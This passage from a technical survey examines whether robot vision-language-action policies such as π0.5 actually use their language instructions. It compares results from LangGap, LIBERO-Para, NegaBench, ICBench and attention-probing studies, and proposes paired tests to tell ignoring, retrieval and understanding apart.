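*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tested π0.5 on the 40 original LIBERO tasks and on 59 new tasks in the same scenes. Each new task keeps the starting layout but changes the object, the destination, the description of which bowl to take, or the action (opening a drawer instead of moving something). Hou and Zhao first checked in the simulator that every new task was physically possible. They ran 20 episodes per task, 1,980 in total.

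π0.5 completed 93.8% of the original tasks and 21.4% of the changed ones. By type of change, it succeeded in 29.3% of episodes with a new object, 11.0% with a new spatial description, 31.7% with a drawer action and none with a new destination. Hou and Zhao conclude that the destination is the part of the sentence π0.5 neglects most severely, and that it partly understands object names.

Their results for individual tasks make that ranking doubtful. The table below sorts the same episodes by suite as well.

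| What changed | Suite | Tasks | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Object | 22 | 166 of 440 | 37.7% |
| Object | Goal | 8 | 54 of 160 | 33.8% |
| Object | Spatial | 8 | 3 of 160 | 1.9% |
| Destination | Spatial | 12 | 0 of 240 | 0% |
| Destination | Goal | 1 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Which bowl | Spatial | 5 | 11 of 100 | 11.0% |
| Drawer action | Spatial | 3 | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |

Twelve of the 13 destination tasks are in Spatial scenes, where π0.5 did almost as badly with new objects as with new destinations, a difference of three episodes. The 29.3% for new objects comes almost entirely from the other two suites, so the apparent difference between kinds of word may be due mostly to the scenes.

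Some of the categories also contain very few tasks. Of the five tasks with spatial descriptions, one accounts for nine of the 11 successes, two had one success each and two had none. Among the drawers, π0.5 opened the middle one in 13 of 20 episodes, the top one in 6 and the bottom one in none, so success varied widely around the 31.7% average. The zero success rate for destinations is also imprecise, because the 260 episodes repeat only 13 tasks. If those were a random sample of possible destination changes, π0.5 might still manage up to a fifth of such tasks.

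The order also changes with the policy. π0 did best on spatial descriptions, at 20.0%, followed by new objects at 10.8%, and never succeeded with drawers. SmolVLA did best on drawers, at 16.7%. These comparisons are not very informative, because in this set-up π0 completed only 48.3% of the original tasks and SmolVLA 38.0%, while other groups have reported about 94% for π0. But π0, SmolVLA and π0.5 all failed in every destination episode, and π0-FAST succeeded in 2.3%. Retraining π0.5 on some of the changed tasks raised its destination score only to 5% or 6%.

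Fewer tests outside LIBERO separate one kind of word from another. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, ran one on a real arm with OpenVLA, a smaller relative called MiniVLA, and a reimplementation of π0. They started from four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, made 55 changes to the scene or the wording, and tested each policy five times on each change. Some rewordings referred to the carrot by its colour, as "the orange object". Others used a spatial relation, as in "the object in the sink", or replaced the verb. None of these rewordings changed the movement the arm had to make.

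OpenVLA was the best of the three when the instruction identified an object by its properties, but it struggled with the other rewordings. Across policies, a good score on one kind of wording did not predict a good score on another. The average correlation was −0.07, compared with 0.84 between different visual changes, such as a new camera angle and a new table colour. The correlation is imprecise with so few policies, but it gives no evidence of a single skill of "understanding language". Training on a much larger collection of robot data did not significantly improve performance on references that involve several objects. Adding questions and answers about images to one VLA's training data improved its performance on three kinds of wording but worsened it on references to colour.

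Words for size and for parts of objects have received even less attention. Gao and colleagues included size in a second study with a two-armed robot, but they report its results combined with those of other changes. LangGap's drawer tasks come closest to testing part words, with one task each for "top", "middle" and "bottom".

### Reaching for the wrong thing or failing to grasp the right one

LangGap records only whether π0.5 completed the task, so a failure could mean that the arm went to the wrong object or that it went to the right one and dropped it. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored these separately in *From Intention to Execution*, using 50 simulated tasks based on the Bridge demonstrations. They counted a policy's intention as correct if the gripper came within 5 cm of the named object at any moment, and also recorded whether it grasped the object and whether it completed the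 task. These are the averages for π0 after fine-tuning on Bridge.

| Tasks | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Object described by its appearance | 95.5% | 56.3% | 43.1% |
| Irrelevant objects added | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% |
| Object described through common knowledge | 89.5% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| Common knowledge and added objects | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

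A successful episode requires all three steps, so

P(success) = P(approach) · P(grasp | approach) · P(completion | grasp).

For the original tasks, this is about 0.99 × 0.79 × 0.61 = 0.48, and nearly all the loss comes after the gripper has reached the right object. Fang and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images and text gives VLAs "good intentions" but that they execute them badly.

That conclusion depends heavily on the scenes. The original ones contain only the object to be moved and the place to put it, so a policy that always approaches the small object would get a perfect score for intention without using the instruction. The 95.5% for descriptions such as "a purple object" is therefore weak evidence that π0 connects "purple" with the colour. The wording did affect the movement, however. When the instruction described a spoon by its colour, π0 still approached it in 92% of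 episodes but grasped it in only 15%, compared with 67% when the instruction used the word "spoon". An unfamiliar phrase can evidently disrupt a grasp even when there is no other object to confuse with the target. In LIBERO scenes, which contain several objects, reaching the right one seems to be a larger part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues more than doubled the share of episodes in which π0.5 lifted a newly requested object just by steering the gripper above it.

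When added objects made a wrong choice possible, π0 still approached the right object in at least 97% of episodes in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, the instruction named the orange juice, and an orange stood next to the carton. The rate dropped from 87.5% to 1.4%, and in 78% of episodes π0 moved something other than the carton. Four other VLA versions also moved the wrong thing in 50% to 74% of episodes. The average of 82.9% in the table combines the five high rates with the one near zero.

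This looks like a binding error, in which the policy treats "orange" as the name of a fruit when it is part of the name of a drink. The count alone doesn't prove this, since a policy might pick up a round fruit more often than a carton regardless of the instruction. Another case makes it more likely that the word influences the choice. When the instruction asked for a rabbit's favourite vegetable, or when the scene contained distracting objects, the policies rarely moved anything but the carrot. When the instruction mentioned a rabbit and a toy rabbit was on the table, wrong attempts rose sharply, most of all for the fine-tuned π0. This increase would be unlikely if the policies ignored the instruction.

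Some policies also fail to treat the object and the destination in an instruction as separate parts. SpatialVLA, another policy in the test, approached a Coke can in every episode when it had to put the can on a plate. When it had to put the can on a wheel, it approached the can in 12.5% of episodes and never grasped it, although picking up the can is the same task in both cases. Both the wheel's appearance and its name were new to the policy, so this may not be a failure of language, but it suggests that the policy had learned "can to plate" more as one unit than as two parts.

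### What the three views make of the uneven pattern

LangGap's drawer results are hard to reconcile with the view that policies ignore language. The usual task in a Spatial scene is to put a bowl on a plate, but π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 episodes when told to. A clumsy attempt at the usual task would not do that, so the instruction must have made the difference. The 240 failures with new destinations in the same scenes could support the narrower claim that π0.5 ignores some words, but that claim would still need to be backed by an explanation of why it ignores those words and not others.

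The retrieval view can explain the drawer results from the training data. One of the ten Goal tasks is to open the middle drawer, and another begins with opening the top one. No LIBERO demonstration in the four suites opens the bottom drawer, which is already open in the one task that uses it. π0.5 succeeded 13 times with the middle drawer, 6 with the top and 0 with the bottom, which follows the same order, although three tasks are too few to prove much. The view can also explain the destination results. A typical Spatial instruction is "pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin and place it ...". Changing the last of its 17 words to "stove" still leaves the original as the nearest trained sentence. This fits the Spatial trials in which Chen and colleagues changed the destination and the arm still used the original one. A request to open a drawer shares almost nothing with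 the Spatial sentence and is much closer to one from Goal.

The results for new objects in the Object suite also roughly fit the idea that an instruction retrieves a trained movement. The changed instruction in this suite is often one the policy was trained on in another scene, and the movement it retrieves succeeds if the object is where it was in the demonstrations for that instruction. The policy would then succeed on some tasks and fail on others, and Hou and Zhao report success rates from 0% to 80% for individual object changes. They suspect that π0.5 succeeds when a new instruction resembles a trained one.

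On the data view, π0.5's failures depend on which words it needed in each training scene. Every Spatial demonstration ends with a bowl on a plate, so neither "bowl" nor "plate" helped to predict the movement there. These are the two words whose replacements π0.5 almost never followed. In Goal, three of the ten tasks differ only in whether the same bowl goes on the plate, on the stove or on top of the cabinet, and π0.5 completes about 97% of Goal tasks. It can therefore follow a destination word, including "stove", in the scene where training required it, so LangGap's 0% is not due to a general inability to understand destinations.

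CLIPort is a problem for a simple version of this view. It needed colour and location words for its training tasks, but it still mostly failed when Wang and colleagues put those words into new combinations. Evidently, a policy that needs a word in one kind of sentence won't necessarily use it in another. The retrieval view predicts this, but it doesn't explain as easily the colours that carried over between CLIPort's tasks.

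Hou and Zhao's tests can't distinguish between the two explanations, because in LIBERO the words that training made necessary are also the ones that appear in trained sentences. An experiment could distinguish them by training two policies with the same objects, one on demonstrations that always take the same object to many destinations and the other on demonstrations that take many objects to the same destination. If the policies failed on opposite halves of the same new instructions, the cause would be the variation in the demonstrations rather than anything about nouns or places as such. CLIPort's yellow blocks are a small, informal version of this test, in which one or two extra examples were enough.

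## Paraphrases, negation, new verbs and impossible requests

π0.5 completed 99.0% of the Object tasks when Chen and colleagues paraphrased the instructions. Someone who understands English would do as well, but so would a machine that never read the sentence. A poor score is just as ambiguous, because it shows that the words matter but not that the policy understands them.

Telling these cases apart takes two changes to the same instruction: a paraphrase, which should leave the movement as it was, and a request for another task, which should alter it. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, combine the two in one number. They hold the camera image fixed and measure how far the policy's predicted movement shifts under each change. If Δ_para is the average shift for a paraphrase and Δ_wrong the average shift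 for another task's sentence, the score is

R = (Δ_wrong − Δ_para) / (Δ_wrong + Δ_para).

A policy that understood every sentence would have R = 1, because a paraphrase would not shift its movements. If a policy reacted to new wording regardless of meaning, the two shifts would be about equal and R would be near 0. If a policy ignored language, both shifts would be zero and R would be undefined. On Goal, R was 0.60 for π0.5, 0.47 for VLA-Adapter (half a billion parameters) and 0.30 for SmolVLA. All three policies respond to both the meaning of an instruction and its wording.

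### 4,092 ways to ask for ten tasks

In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the ten Goal instructions. They chose Goal because it is the suite in which a policy needs the instruction. A paraphrase can keep the object reference, add words to it, or replace it with one of two kinds of synonym, such as "cooktop" for "stove". It can also keep the action wording or change it in one of ten ways, which range from a new verb to a question or a hint. The 4 × 11 combinations give 43 kinds of paraphrase, excluding the one that leaves both parts unchanged. Of the 4,092 paraphrases, 870 change only the action wording, 259 change only the object reference, and 2,963 change both.

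None of the policies had seen these paraphrases in training.

| Policy | Original Goal instructions | LIBERO-Para | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal only | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four times as many tasks | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 |
| π0.5, only the action expert fine-tuned | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 |
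| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 |

Every score is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so these policies do use some information from sentences they were not trained on. Training OpenVLA-OFT on more tasks did not help, presumably because each extra task also came with only one sentence.

Kim and colleagues attribute most of the loss to changes in object names. Depending on the policy, success was 20 to 51 points lower with a synonym than with the original name, and they conclude that policies match surface keywords. But their averages by action wording suggest that the loss grows as the whole sentence departs from the training instruction. Across the policies, success was 82.7% when the action wording stayed the same and about 48% when the request became a question or a hint. Paraphrases that keep the action wording must change the object reference, so that change alone seems to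 do modest damage. Success was lowest, at 30.4%, when a hint also used a synonym for the object.

Their own difficulty measure points the same way. For each paraphrase they compute a distance from the original,

PD = 1 − (S_K + S_T) / 2,

where S_K measures how well the content words match in meaning and S_T how similar the two sentences are in grammatical structure. When distant paraphrases count for more, π0.5's score falls from 71.4 to 65.4 and VLA-Adapter's from 46.3 to 36.1. A policy that looks up the nearest trained sentence would behave like this, although harder sentences would also trouble a policy that understood imperfectly.

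π0.5 scored 81.5% with Jiang and colleagues' random nouns, higher than with LIBERO-Para's paraphrases, which preserve the meaning. The two groups may have used different weights, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the keyword explanation, because if object keywords selected the task, random nouns should have lowered the score drastically.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the failures were clumsy attempts at the right task. They averaged the successful paths for each task and measured how far each failed path was from that average. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were further from it than any successful path. They infer that in these cases the policy had misidentified the task. That would fit the switches to other trained tasks that Chen and colleagues recorded, but distance cannot show whether the arm was carrying out another task or wandering.

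### Why some paraphrases cost almost nothing

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran LIBERO-Para three times on each of six released policies. The six scored within two points of each other on ordinary LIBERO, but their scores on the paraphrases ranged from 51.2% for FastWAM, which uses a learned video model, to 82.2% for UnifoLM-VLA-0. π0.5 scored 71.3%, almost exactly what the original LIBERO-Para study reported.

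GR00T N1.7 scored 74.3%, slightly better than π0.5. But when Chen and colleagues swapped the positions of two objects, GR00T N1.7 almost never succeeded, while π0.5 sometimes did. Tolerance of new wording is evidently a poor guide to whether a policy looks for the object.

Other paraphrase tests have barely lowered π0.5's success rate. It fell by one point in Xie and Alanwar's swapped Goal episodes and by less than two in Chen and colleagues' Goal test. Yin and Zhang's results suggest that the difference from LIBERO-Para comes from the paraphrases. They wrote one paraphrase by hand for each Goal task, and π0.5's success fell only from 96% to 90%, although the same policy scored 73.6% on LIBERO-Para. Their sentences mostly keep the familiar nouns. For example, "put the wine bottle on the rack" becomes "place the bottle of wine onto the rack", and "turn on the stove" becomes "switch the stove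 on". In LIBERO-Para, 72% of the instructions change both the action wording and the object reference. Smaller policies still did much worse on Yin and Zhang's milder paraphrases, with VLA-Adapter falling from 94% to 56% and SmolVLA from 92% to 7%.

Studies count anything from an added prefix to a riddle-like rewording as a paraphrase. Xie and Alanwar replaced their first paraphrases for Spatial because these only added words before the original sentence. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a language model to write variants in which a bowl is on the table and "its new spot is on the plate". Results also depend on the suite. Wang and colleagues' six policies had a higher average on the language variants in LIBERO-Plus, 84% against 71%, and ranked differently. LIBERO-Plus draws on all four suites, and in three of them a policy can do most tasks without using the instruction.

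The baseline instructions can also include paraphrases. According to *CoBoVLA* (2026), some versions of LIBERO take the instruction from a field in the task file where five of the ten Goal instructions are already reworded. Tests that use these versions as the baseline therefore underestimate the loss from rewording.

Training on varied wording does help. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) added 20 paraphrases of each of 40 LIBERO instructions to the training data of a policy with under a billion parameters, using new verbs, object synonyms and polite forms. Without the paraphrases, the policy scored 12.3 points lower on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions and no worse on its six visual and physical changes. The data view predicts this, because a policy trained on one sentence per task never has to learn which differences in wording are unimportant.

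### Instructions in other languages

Translating an instruction keeps its meaning but replaces almost every word. *When Does Language Matter?* tested OpenVLA-OFT and also tested π0.5 on LIBERO instructions in nine languages other than English. The most useful comparison is with giving no instruction, and *When Vision Overrides Language* reports the figures for that.

| Suite | π0.5, no instruction | π0.5, nine languages | OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, nine languages |
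|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 68.2% | 67.8–75.4% | 83.2% | 49.2–64.0% |
| Object | 56.6% | 67.8–80.8% | 98.2% | 73.2–97.8% |
| Goal | 10.2% | 11.4–16.8% | 10.0% | 6.4–15.2% |
| Long | 71.6% | 70.8–77.6% | 85.0% | 65.0–84.4% |

π0.5 scored little higher with an instruction in French or Korean than with no instruction, except on Object. OpenVLA-OFT often scored lower with a French or Korean instruction than with none, and on Spatial every foreign language left it at least 19 points below its score with no instruction. Failure to understand the text can't explain that drop, because a blank instruction also gives the policy nothing to understand. The foreign text must have interfered with what the policy would otherwise have done from the scene. The figures come from different research groups, but the gap is too large to be explained by small differences in set-up.

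Part of any drop in performance from rewording may therefore be due to interference, so the size of the drop does not measure how much the policy depends on the sentence's meaning.

Poor translations are an unlikely cause. When the researchers translated the sentences back into English, the policies' predictions matched those for the original sentences 98% to 99% of the time. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on Chinese instructions also narrowed the gap, raising its success on Goal with such instructions from 9.8% to 76.4%.

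### A sentence for the wrong task

On Goal, Yin and Zhang also tested giving the policy instructions for a different task. They had modified π0.5 to take in the instruction twice, once through its own language model and once through T5, a separate text encoder that has no access to the image. When both received the right paraphrase, the policy completed 75.6% of the LIBERO-Para tasks. Success fell to 2.9% when the policy's own language model received a paraphrase for a different task, but only to 74.0% when T5 alone did.

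Guessing would have produced about 10%, so 2.9% suggests that the arm was following the wrong instruction, although Yin and Zhang counted only completions of the original task. π0.5 keeps doing the task when the wording changes but mostly stops doing it when the request changes, so its stability on Goal cannot be explained by it ignoring the instructions.

The same pair of tests cannot rule out retrieval, because a policy that matched each paraphrase to the right trained sentence would pass both.

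### Verbs

The verb in a Goal instruction is almost redundant. Each of the ten sentences names a different set of things. If the only noun is "stove", the task is to turn it on. If the nouns are "plate" and "stove", the task is to push the plate. A policy that skipped every verb could therefore still identify all ten tasks, or in terms of conditional entropy,

H(verb | nouns) = 0.

Kim and colleagues make the related point that tabletop robots generally have few basic movements, and most objects allow only a few of those. They offer this as one reason why new action wording does less harm than new object names. For the same reason, a policy might never learn what the verbs mean.

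Replacing the verb with one that has a different meaning shows whether a policy interprets new verbs or ignores them. When Chen and colleagues changed only the verb in Goal instructions in this way, π0.5 still did the original task in 27 of 33 trials, so at least some of its tolerance of new verbs comes from ignoring them. This is the noun lock-in that Liu, Sima and colleagues expected. π0.5 did change its action in LangGap's drawer tasks, but those instructions also introduced the word "drawer", so they are not a counterexample.

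Testing an invented verb might not reveal much, since no movement would be correct. Comparing two instructions with the same nouns but different real verbs, such as "put the bowl on the plate" and "push the bowl towards the plate", would be more informative, provided that the robot had learned both actions.

### Telling a robot what not to do

Negation, unlike paraphrase, changes the meaning of an instruction while barely changing its wording, as when "pick up the drink that is red" becomes "pick up the drink that is not red." *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces NegaBench, a benchmark for negated instructions with ten simulated scenarios for a two-armed robot. The exclusions concern an object ("any food except the chips"), an attribute ("not red"), a comparison ("not the nearest one"), a destination ("do not place it into the box"), or several of these at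 once.

They first fine-tuned three policies on affirmative requests only. Then they tried two remedies. One was to train on demonstrations of the negated requests as well, and the other was NegaAlign, which adds small trainable layers to the affirmative-only policy.

| Policy | Affirmative requests | Negated requests | Negated, after negated demonstrations | Negated, with NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
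| GR00T | 71.09% | 1.05% | 68.85% | 57.75% |
| π0 | 68.20% | 15.40% | 71.25% | 63.30% |
| π0.5 | 92.77% | 2.60% | 88.60% | 88.45% |

π0.5 could carry out 92.77% of the affirmative requests but only 2.60% of the negated ones. If it hadn't read the qualifying phrase, it would have had to choose between the permitted option and the excluded one, and would often have been right by luck. So it must have been reading the word after "not" and, in all likelihood, doing what the sentence ruled out, as it does in the episodes that Li and colleagues illustrate. This would happen if the policy matched each instruction to the nearest sentence from its training, because that sentence is usually the affirmative request for the excluded item.

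π0's higher score is no sign of better understanding. In a scene with a full cup and an empty one, it succeeded in 52% of episodes with affirmative requests and in 52% with the negated one. These are the figures one would expect from a policy that picked up a cup without regard to whether it was full. π0 looked better at negation in this scene because it had probably neglected the adjective that "not" applied to.

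NegaAlign leaves all the original weights as they are. In π0.5, it places a small module before each of eight middle layers of the vision-language model, adding 11.6 million weights to 3.7 billion. Each module condenses the words of the instruction into a content code c and a polarity code. From c it computes a new code r, which should stand for a permitted affirmative request, such as picking up the green drink. From the polarity code it computes a gate g between 0 and 1. It then changes the internal state h of each word to

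h′ = h + g · M(r − c),

where M turns the difference between the two codes into a correction for that word. For an affirmative request g should be near 0, so the policy works as before. For a negated one it should be near 1, and the correction moves the sentence towards the permitted request.

Training uses existing images and no new movements. Li and colleagues give an unmodified copy of the policy the same image twice, once with the permitted request and once with the excluded one, and note where its internal representation of the image differs most, typically around the two objects. They then train the modules so that the negated request produces the same representation in those places as the permitted one. Without this matching, success on negated requests was 21.35%. When they kept the matching but replaced the module with an ungated layer, success on negated requests was 86.65%, but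 success on affirmative requests fell to 40.52% because the correction applied to every sentence.

It is uncertain whether the modules learned negation. All 13 of NegaBench's negated instructions appear in the list used to train the modules, each with its permitted and excluded counterparts. Li and colleagues say they aim to adapt a policy to a given set of negated instructions, and they succeed at that. But a module could reach 88.45% by learning 13 rewrites, such as "not red" to "green". An easy check would be to test exclusions missing from the list. It has instructions that exclude the red drink, the nearest cup, the chips and the fries, but none that exclude the green drink, the farthest cup or the hamburger. A policy that had learned what "not" does would handle the missing exclusions too, while one that had learned rewrites would probably fail.

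On a real arm, NegaAlign raised π0.5's success on five everyday instructions with exclusions from 31 to 222 of 250 trials, but the test sentences were again those used in training. When told to put a bowl in the microwave "except the stainless-steel bowl", the unmodified policy failed all 50 trials, although it succeeded in 49 of 50 when the instruction named the bowl to use. With NegaAlign, the policy still put the steel bowl in when asked to, so the modules had not simply taught it to avoid steel bowls.

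Rewriting the instruction in plain text worked less well. Li and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to turn each request into an affirmative command for π0.5, and the success rate on negated requests was 55.70%. The rewritten command sometimes left out the exclusion and specified "any food".

### Requests that the scene rules out

Some instructions are impossible to carry out. In *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built ICBench, a benchmark of such instructions, by changing a word or two in LIBERO instructions. They asked for a white bowl when the bowls were black, gave the destination a false colour, made both changes, or replaced a spatial relation, so that the wine bottle had to go under the cabinet instead of on top. They left the scene unchanged and counted how often each policy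 completed the original task. The ranges cover the four kinds of contradiction.

| Suite | π0, normal | π0, contradictory | π0.5, normal | π0.5, contradictory | OpenVLA-OFT, normal | OpenVLA-OFT, contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.8% | 89.8–96.2% | 97.4% | 96.2–97.8% | 97.6% | 92.4–97.8% |
| Object | 98.8% | 90.2–98.2% | 98.4% | 88.2–96.4% | 98.4% | 96.2–99.8% |
| Goal | 95.8% | 76.4–90.2% | 97.6% | 90.4–94.2% | 98.0% | 90.2–98.4% |

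Zhang and colleagues call this "linguistic blindness" and measure it by how much success drops when the contradictory instruction replaces the normal one. A small drop indicates that the policy ignores language. They also propose correcting the policies' attention at run time.

The diagnosis of blindness goes too far. OpenVLA-OFT's success on Goal drops by less than one point under three of the four contradictions, but it completes only 10.0% of Goal tasks with no instruction. The policy must have used the rest of the sentence to select the task, and only the altered word had no effect. The same is true of π0 on Object, where it succeeds in 26.8% of episodes with a blank instruction and in at least 90.2% with a contradictory one. ICBench measures sensitivity to particular words, most of which these policies never needed. For example, no task in the four LIBERO suites requires a choice between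 a black bowl and a white one.

What the robot should do is also debatable. If there are only black bowls, a person asked for the white one might reasonably pass a black one. Putting a bottle on top of a cabinet after being asked to put it underneath is more clearly a mistake, and OpenVLA-OFT did the original Goal task in 90.2% of the episodes where the instruction contained a false spatial relation. However, these policies have no way to object, because they only output movements and no demonstration shows an operator declining a request.

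*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight policies on a wider range of impossible requests. Its 1,413 cases include instructions that contradict themselves, name something that isn't there, presuppose a false spatial relation, or ask for something physically impossible. Completion of the original task fell by at least 17.3 points for every policy and by 56.2 points for OpenVLA. Most drops on ICBench were below ten points. The most likely reason is that ICBench changes as little of the sentence as possible, while many of the newer cases combine several conflicts or several steps.

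A lower completion rate need not mean that the robot has stopped trying. Hou and colleagues therefore pair every impossible request with the ordinary version of the task, from the same starting state, and look at failures only where the policy succeeded on the ordinary version. For each run they measure how much closer the gripper comes to the original object,

A = (distance at the start) − (smallest distance reached),

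and divide A in the impossible case by A in the ordinary one. If the gripper normally closes in by 28 cm and still closes in by 21 cm after an impossible request, the ratio is 0.75.

They found that policies that failed had often kept approaching the original object, a pattern they call "Failed Persistence". For every policy, the first 20 actions had an average similarity above 0.65 to those in the ordinary run. That number is hard to judge without knowing the similarity between two different feasible tasks in the same scene, because an arm that always starts in the same pose and reaches down towards the table will make similar first movements for many requests.

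Adding a prompt telling policies to check each request before acting, and not to act if it was impossible, did not reliably help. Some policies also did worse on ordinary tasks with this prompt. Such a prompt mostly adds unfamiliar text for a policy trained on short commands.

Training can give a policy a way to refuse. Hou and colleagues describe Instruct-Verify-and-Act (Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) as teaching a VLA to detect a false premise and respond with a clarification or correction before it acts. This training changes the policy's possible outputs as well as the examples it learns from. As with NegaAlign, the harder test is whether the policy recognizes kinds of false premise that were not in its training.

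### Pairs of tests for the same policy

A policy that follows the meaning of an instruction should act the same way when the instruction is heavily reworded, but differently when a single changed word alters the meaning. A policy that matches each instruction to the most similar training sentence will tend to get both cases wrong. π0.5 has made errors on paraphrases in LIBERO-Para and on negation in NegaBench, but the two tests used weights trained on different demonstrations. Running both kinds of test on the same weights would show whether the errors have a common cause.

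| Two requests | Policy that ignores the changed words | Policy that uses the nearest trained sentence | Policy that understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A roundabout paraphrase, then a plain request for another task | Does the same task twice | Often fails the paraphrase, does the other task | Does what each sentence asks |
| "Put the bowl on the plate", then "push the bowl towards the plate" | Puts it there twice | Puts it there twice | Puts it there, then pushes it |
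| "Not the red drink", then "not the green drink", with only "not red" in training | Takes the same drink twice | Takes the green drink twice | Takes the green drink, then the red one |
| "The white bowl" with only a black one present, then with both | Pays no attention to colour either time | Does whatever the nearest sentence asked for | Takes the black bowl or none, then the white one |

Experimenters need to record which object the gripper touched as well as the success rate. In the third row, a policy that takes the green drink twice could have the same success rate as one that drops half of what it picks up. The tests in the second and third rows also work only if the policy has already made both movements in response to plain instructions.

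A policy that passed all four tests might still be reaching for the place where the bowl usually stands. To rule that out, each pair needs a version that puts the named object where it never appeared in training.

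## Whether the network locates the object that was named

When someone moves the soup and π0.5 reaches for the spot where the soup used to be, an onlooker can't tell what went wrong. Robot training may have damaged the network's ability to find a named object in an image. The network may find the soup, but its location may not affect how the arm moves. Or the location may affect the arm, but too weakly to outweigh a tendency learned in training. All three faults produce the same failed grasp, so researchers have looked inside the networks to tell them apart.

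In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues began by testing six policies on five Object tasks. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, left the instruction unchanged, and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA, SmolVLA, π0 and π0-FAST closed it at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved object in 42.

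In this test, the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut lead to the same spot. The companion test with a new request showed that OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly follow the scene. The words steer the three π policies, but mostly to remembered places. It is still unclear whether the words also lead the network to the named object.

### What robot training does to visual knowledge

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, looked for damage by comparing OpenVLA with Prismatic, the image-and-text model it was built from. They showed both models a simulated table with several boards, each with a picture on it, and asked whether a certain board was there and whether it was on the left, centre or right. An answer counted only if both parts were correct.

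| What the board showed | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% |
| Arrow | 47% | 26% |
| Weather icon | 62% | 32% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% |

Kachaev and colleagues suggest that robot training erases knowledge that robot data never requires, and that colour survives because it helps to choose an action. This is close to the data view. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-Trace* that tests of this kind may be confounded, because a network trained to output movements may have become worse at answering in words, regardless of what it can still see. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA's colour score did not change even though it had to answer the colour questions in the same format.

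OpenVLA seems to have lost less of its ability to recognize objects than of its ability to connect them with words, if two measurements are a fair guide. A simple classifier trained on OpenVLA's internal image features identified the subject of ordinary photographs, from 100 categories, with 79.9% accuracy, and with 77.5% accuracy after the network was further fine-tuned on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. But the network's internal states for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife", which formed separate clusters in Prismatic, overlapped in OpenVLA.

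### Attention from the name to the object

Zhang and colleagues measured that connection through attention. In a transformer, each token updates its internal state with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. Token i gives token j the weight

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik),

where s_ij scores how well the two match. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens of an object's name, such as "wine bottle", and asked how much weight they gave to the image patches showing that object. They divided this by the average weight per patch, so a value of 1 means no preference. As a control, they measured the same patches while the instruction named something else. These are averages over nine objects, each moved to new places.

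| Policy | Attention to the object under its own name | Attention to it when the instruction names another object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |

The object's name makes almost no difference in OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA. π0-FAST shows a weak preference for the named object, and only π0.5 clearly picks it out after it has been moved. When the wine bottle was moved, the share of attention from its name that fell on the new position rose from 0% to 30%.

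All three π policies were built from the same image-and-text model, PaliGemma, which also shifts its attention to the moved bottle. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the intermediate versions, after broad robot training and before any LIBERO demonstrations. At that stage π0.5 still shifted its attention to the bottle, but π0 and π0-FAST no longer did, and fine-tuning all three on the same LIBERO data didn't remove this difference. A plausible reason is that π0.5's broad training included web data alongside robot data, which would have kept the model associating object names with regions of an image. But the models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't show whether the web data was responsible.

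In the scenes with a new request, π0.5's attention from the requested item's name to the item itself in the first frame was 4.5 times the average. Its attention from the name to whatever stood where that item had been in training was 2.3 times the average. But the arm usually went to the training location and almost never to the item.

An attention map from a single scene can also mislead, because the result may depend on which object is named. Jiang and colleagues illustrate a failure of grounding in π0.5 with one scene in which they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce and the attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce. But BBQ sauce is an exception. In all ten frames that Zhang and colleagues examined, some other object's name drew more attention to the BBQ sauce bottle than its own name did, whereas the soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice each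 received the most attention from their own names.

Attention from the action tokens is even harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues found that it concentrates on the robot and the objects it is handling, and that it moves from the stove to the moka pot as π0.5 turns on the stove and then fetches the pot. They interpret this as spatial grounding that follows the order of the instruction. But a policy that repeated a memorized movement while attending only to the area around its gripper would produce much the same attention map.

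### Reading the request from the network's internal states

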